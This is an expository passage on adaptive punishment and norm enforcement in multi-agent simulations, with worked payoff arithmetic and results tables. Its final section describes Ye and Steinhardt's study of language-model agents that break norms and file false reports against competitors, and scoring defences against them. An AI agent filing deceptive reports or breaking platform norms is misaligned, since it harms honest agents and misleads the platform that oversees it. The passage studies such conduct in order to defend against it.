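In their 2011 simulations, Villatoro and colleagues tied the size of the penalty to the number of defectors. Agents play the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners, and those who cooperate can then penalise a partner who defected. The penalty rises by 0.1 if the number of defectors has not fallen since the previous round and is above a tolerated level. It falls by 0.1 if the number has fallen or is below that level.

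Suppose the penalty is 2. A defector facing a cooperator then gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as for cooperating. If the number of defectors rises from 20 to 25, and the rule tolerates only 10, the penalty goes up to 2.1 and defecting yields 2.9. Agents start to cooperate, so the penalty falls back to 2 and then to 1.9. Defecting now yields 3.1, and agents return to it. Villatoro and colleagues saw such cycles among agents that used penalties alone.

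They compared this rule with a fixed penalty of 5. In half of the comparison, agents that had recognised the norm also told offenders they had broken it.

| Penalty | Penalties per round | Average size | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no message | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted, no message | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Fixed, mostly with a message | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Adjusted, mostly with a message | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

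Adjusting the penalty reduced the total by 55 per cent without messages and by 46 per cent with them. (Villatoro and colleagues state 66 and 56 per cent, which don't match their own figures.) Adding messages to the fixed penalty reduced the total by 67 per cent, more than adjusting the penalty did. Without messages, adjustment reduced the total only because agents imposed fewer penalties, as the average penalty was no smaller.

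A fixed penalty of 5 is also an easy standard to beat, because agents that sent messages reached high cooperation with a fixed penalty of 3 too. The advantage of messages is partly built in, as it was in the simulation of the Valencia experiment, because a penalty with a message adds three times as much to a norm's salience as a penalty without one. Villatoro and colleagues tuned these weights with data from experiments on people, so the weights aren't arbitrary, but the simulation can't confirm them. The agents also ignore their losses from punishing when they decide whether to punish again, which rules out second-order free-riding.

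In a further test, Villatoro and colleagues added new free-riders after 5,000 rounds. One hundred were enough to destroy cooperation among agents that used penalties alone. Agents that also sent messages kept cooperation high when up to 200 free-riders joined, because a salient norm made them slow to change their behaviour.

Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, also found such cycles in a mathematical model where enforcement grows stricter as defection spreads and relaxes as cooperation spreads. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. Without enforcement, a defector facing a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −0.6. Enforcement takes some or all of the defector's 2 points and may pass part of them on to the cooperator.

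If exploited cooperators receive 80 per cent of what defectors lose, the population settles with half its members cooperating. At 60 per cent, cooperation and enforcement rise and fall forever. At 20 per cent, the population can get stuck with nobody cooperating and enforcement at its maximum. A lone cooperator would then get −0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.2, less than the 0 that defectors get from one another.

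Penalties that also hit cooperators can do more harm than no penalties. Ke and colleagues describe a second game in which an exploited cooperator gets 0.6 instead of −0.6, so 37.5 per cent of the population would cooperate without enforcement. If each penalty lowers the exploited cooperator's payoff by 80 per cent as much as the defector's, cooperation disappears. As cooperation declines, enforcement becomes stricter, which makes cooperating even less attractive. Responding to defection with more punishment could therefore be dangerous in a group that often punishes cooperators, as players in Muscat and Athens did.

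### Adjusting to each offender's record

Under the rule of Villatoro and colleagues, a first offender and a persistent one face the same penalty. In their version of the metanorms game, Mahmoud and colleagues let each punisher consider the offender's record. If the punisher remembers d defections and c acts of compliance, the penalty is

d / (d + c) × d × unit.

If the unit is 9, as in Axelrod's fixed penalty, an agent that has defected once in ten opportunities loses 0.1 × 1 × 9 = 0.9 points. An agent that has defected ten times in 100 has the same defection rate but loses 0.1 × 10 × 9 = 9 points, because it has defected more times. An agent that has defected at all of its first six opportunities loses 1 × 6 × 9 = 54 points.

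Punishers remember only a limited number of recent acts. Without this limit, an agent with ten defections followed by 30 acts of compliance would still face a penalty of 22.5 for its next defection, although it had largely reformed. If punishers remembered only the last 20 acts, the old defections would no longer count.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this rule with 1,000 agents in scale-free networks. It made agents more willing to punish than fixed penalties did. Penalties peaked at about 54 for bold agents with few neighbours and about 23 for bold hubs, which many neighbours punish at once. The penalties then dropped quickly because the agents stopped defecting.

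The rule also worked with a unit of 1, whereas a fixed penalty of 1 failed. An agent gains 3 points by defecting, so if it has a single neighbour that always punishes it, the penalty exceeds the gain at the fourth defection in a row. The designer therefore needs only a rough guess at the right unit, though a low unit takes longer to work. A unit of 1 took about 140 penalties to make a reluctant punisher do its part, compared with 25 for a unit of 9.

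Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that their rule requires less punishment overall. They show how penalties changed for a few pairs of agents but give no totals, so this reduction is less certain than the one in the earlier study.

Both rules respond to persistent defection with larger penalties. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents instead punish less often when punishment has not worked. An agent divides the past into periods and punishes with a probability equal to the share of periods in which punishment seemed effective, usually because defections fell or were already rare. If punishment failed in three periods out of eight, the probability is 5/8. The size of the penalty depends on how bad the act was. In a public goods game, contributing nothing drew the full penalty, contributing a tenth of the endowment drew 79 per cent of it, and a fifth drew 70 per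 cent.

Penalizing an agent less once it has defected for long enough avoids wasting penalties on an agent that never responds. But it could also reward persistent defection.

In four games where all the agents learned, punishing the right acts mattered far more than adjusting how often they punished. Earnings in groups that punished every defection they recognised were within 0.2 per cent of those in groups that adjusted the frequency. When the researchers replaced the trained network that recognises defection with an untrained one, earnings fell by 73 per cent in one game and by more in the others.

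### A central regulator

Each peer sees only part of what happens, so some designers have a central supervisor set sanctions. The supervisor combines two roles from the process model of Nardin and colleagues, the controller that watches the results and the legislator that changes the rules.

One such supervisor manages 40 or 80 simulated cars on a ring road. It can set a fine between 0 and 3 for speeding and another for driving too close to the car in front. It aims to have cars complete their laps reasonably quickly and few come to a standstill. It doesn't aim for full compliance, because a norm can be useless or even harmful when everyone obeys it. The supervisor uses traffic records to estimate how likely it is to meet its goals when drivers obey each norm and when they break it. It then tries to reduce violations if obeying the norm helps, and allows more if breaking the norm helps.

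The supervisor chooses a new fine using an estimate of what drivers would pay to speed. Suppose a quarter of them would pay up to 2, another quarter up to 1, and the rest nothing. A fine of 1 leaves half of the drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none. If 30 per cent now speed under a fine of 1, the supervisor can reduce speeding by raising the fine to 2, because at most 25 per cent would then speed.

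Researchers tested six methods of revising fines in 12 experiments, each with 256 possible combinations of fines across two traffic conditions. In the hardest experiment, only three combinations met the target. The best method found one after about 12 revisions on average and the others after 20 to 52, while trying new combinations at random would have taken about 63. The best method worked out the changes for both norms together, while the worst treated each norm as if violations of the other would stay the same. When many combinations met the target, the choice of method mattered little, and random choice would have found one within a few tries.

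These results depend on drivers' preferences being estimated accurately and staying the same. Sometimes no fine will help because the norm itself is wrong. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues therefore use records of agents' behaviour to create and revise the norms themselves, in their case prohibitions with conditions and deadlines.

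A regulator can also learn by reinforcement, like the agents it regulates. Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, tested one in a game where five players take turns consuming up to 1,500 units of a shared resource. After each has had a turn, a stock of R units grows by

0.3 × R × (1 − R / 50,000).

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it adds 3,750, enough for each of the five players to take 750 indefinitely. If each takes 1,500, they remove twice as much as can grow back, and the stock soon runs out. The regulator sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier that scales the fine for exceeding it. The regulator's reward is the group's total consumption.

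In the first experiment, the regulator could change the norm every 50, 100, 200 or 500 turns, in games of at most 1,000 turns. Frequent changes generally worked better. With changes every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per game. It fell by about a third after some 4,000 games, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. With changes every 500 turns, consumption never reached the level achieved with more frequent changes. A regulator that acts only twice per game has little chance to correct a mistake before the stock runs out. It also gets less practice, so part of the advantage of frequent changes may come from faster learning.

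In the second experiment, Cheang and colleagues fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator set only the limit. Groups with multipliers of 2 and 3 consumed more in total than groups with lower ones. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no clear improvement. Cheang and colleagues ran each version ten times and don't know whether the pattern holds for multipliers above 3.

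### Why harsher fines may not work better on people

In this game a fine is only a negative reward, so a harsher fine gives players a stronger signal to learn from. Players can't resent the fine, retaliate or treat it as the price of a service. The regulator knows exactly how much each player takes, so it never fines the wrong one. It measures success by how much the players consume, and even large fines don't reduce that figure.

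People's reactions can make severe penalties more harmful. Larger penalties could reduce a group's earnings even more than those in Valencia did, and provoke more of the retaliation that Masclet and colleagues suspected among high contributors. The fine in Haifa is weaker evidence against severity because it was small. A fine of several hundred shekels might well have made parents punctual.

Suppose an inspector misjudges one person in ten. Someone who complies expects to pay a tenth of the fine, and someone who violates the norm expects to pay nine-tenths. Tripling the fine triples the difference between these amounts, so a learner that responds only to payoffs would comply more. But it also triples what people who comply expect to pay, and people may stop seeing the fine as a sign of what the group expects, as may have happened in the cities where players often punished cooperators.

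Severe penalties can also remove the incentive to limit a violation. If taking one unit too many brings the maximum fine, someone who has already done so risks no larger fine by taking 500. Penalties that grow with the violation avoid this problem.

The simulation therefore leaves out most of the reasons why severe fines might fail, though none of this shows that mild fines work best on people.

### Reports from peers

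Many enforcers depend on reports from other agents, and some agents file false reports against competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested defences in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a fishery. Half of the language-model agents mostly behaved well, and the other half were prone to breaking norms. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterwards.

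The simplest defence is to have a small language model check each report before the platform acts. But checking every report is expensive, and agents lose nothing when the platform rejects their false reports. Ye and Steinhardt therefore give each reporter a reliability score based on its v valid and f false reports. With equal weights, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

In the escalating version, each false report counts for more than the one before:

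(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

They set k to 3. A new reporter starts with a score of 2/3 in both versions. After one valid and two false reports, its score is 3/6 = 0.5 with equal weights and 3 / (3 + 1 + 3 × 3) = 3/13 ≈ 0.23 with escalating weights.

When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and it checks the accusation only once the total reaches 2/3. A new reporter's score is high enough to trigger a check alone, but it takes two reporters with scores of 0.5 each, or three with scores of 0.23 each. A false report reduces the reporter's influence but never leads directly to the reporter's removal.

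Without escalation, an agent could make up for false reports with valid ones. If false and valid reports had equal weight, 33 of an agent's first 100 reports could be false without its score falling below 2/3. If every false report counted three times as much as a valid one, the limit would be 14, and with escalating weights it is 5.

Ye and Steinhardt tested four kinds of badly behaved agent in each of the three environments, running each of the 12 settings eight times. They measured how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

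| What the platform does | Lowest result | Highest result | Settings where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checks each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Checks each report and removes the author of a rejected one | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| Uses scores with equal weights | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| Uses scores with escalating weights | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Escalating scores came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and were never close to random. In eight settings they also required less checking than the mechanism that checks every report, though in the worst case they required 71 per cent more.

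Removing the author of a rejected report gave the best result most often, but it also gave the lowest result in the table. It works well when badly behaved agents file many false reports, because each rejected report exposes one of them. However, it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. Escalating scores are safer for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face.

Harsher scoring did not reliably help. Ye and Steinhardt tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for k, which sets how harsh the scoring is, and 3 did best in six of nine settings. They ran each setting only four times in this test, and they think chance explains the cases where a higher value won.

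Escalating scores may become unfair over time, because old mistakes count forever. Suppose an honest reporter is wrong one time in ten. After 20 reports its score is still 0.67, but after 100 it is only 0.36, compared with 0.89 under equal weights. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A limited memory like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used would protect honest reporters, but it would also let dishonest ones recover their influence by waiting.

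Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simple and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. Someone could also attack the language model that checks the reports. Their mathematical analysis covers a single reporter with fixed habits, so it doesn't show how well the scores would work against agents that coordinate or adapt.

Ye and Steinhardt's results cover which agents the platform removes, but don't show whether the threat of removal makes the remaining agents behave better. Removal is what Nardin and colleagues call incapacitation, and it works even if the removed agent learns nothing. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility. These would harm wrongly accused agents less, but might also deter fewer violations.
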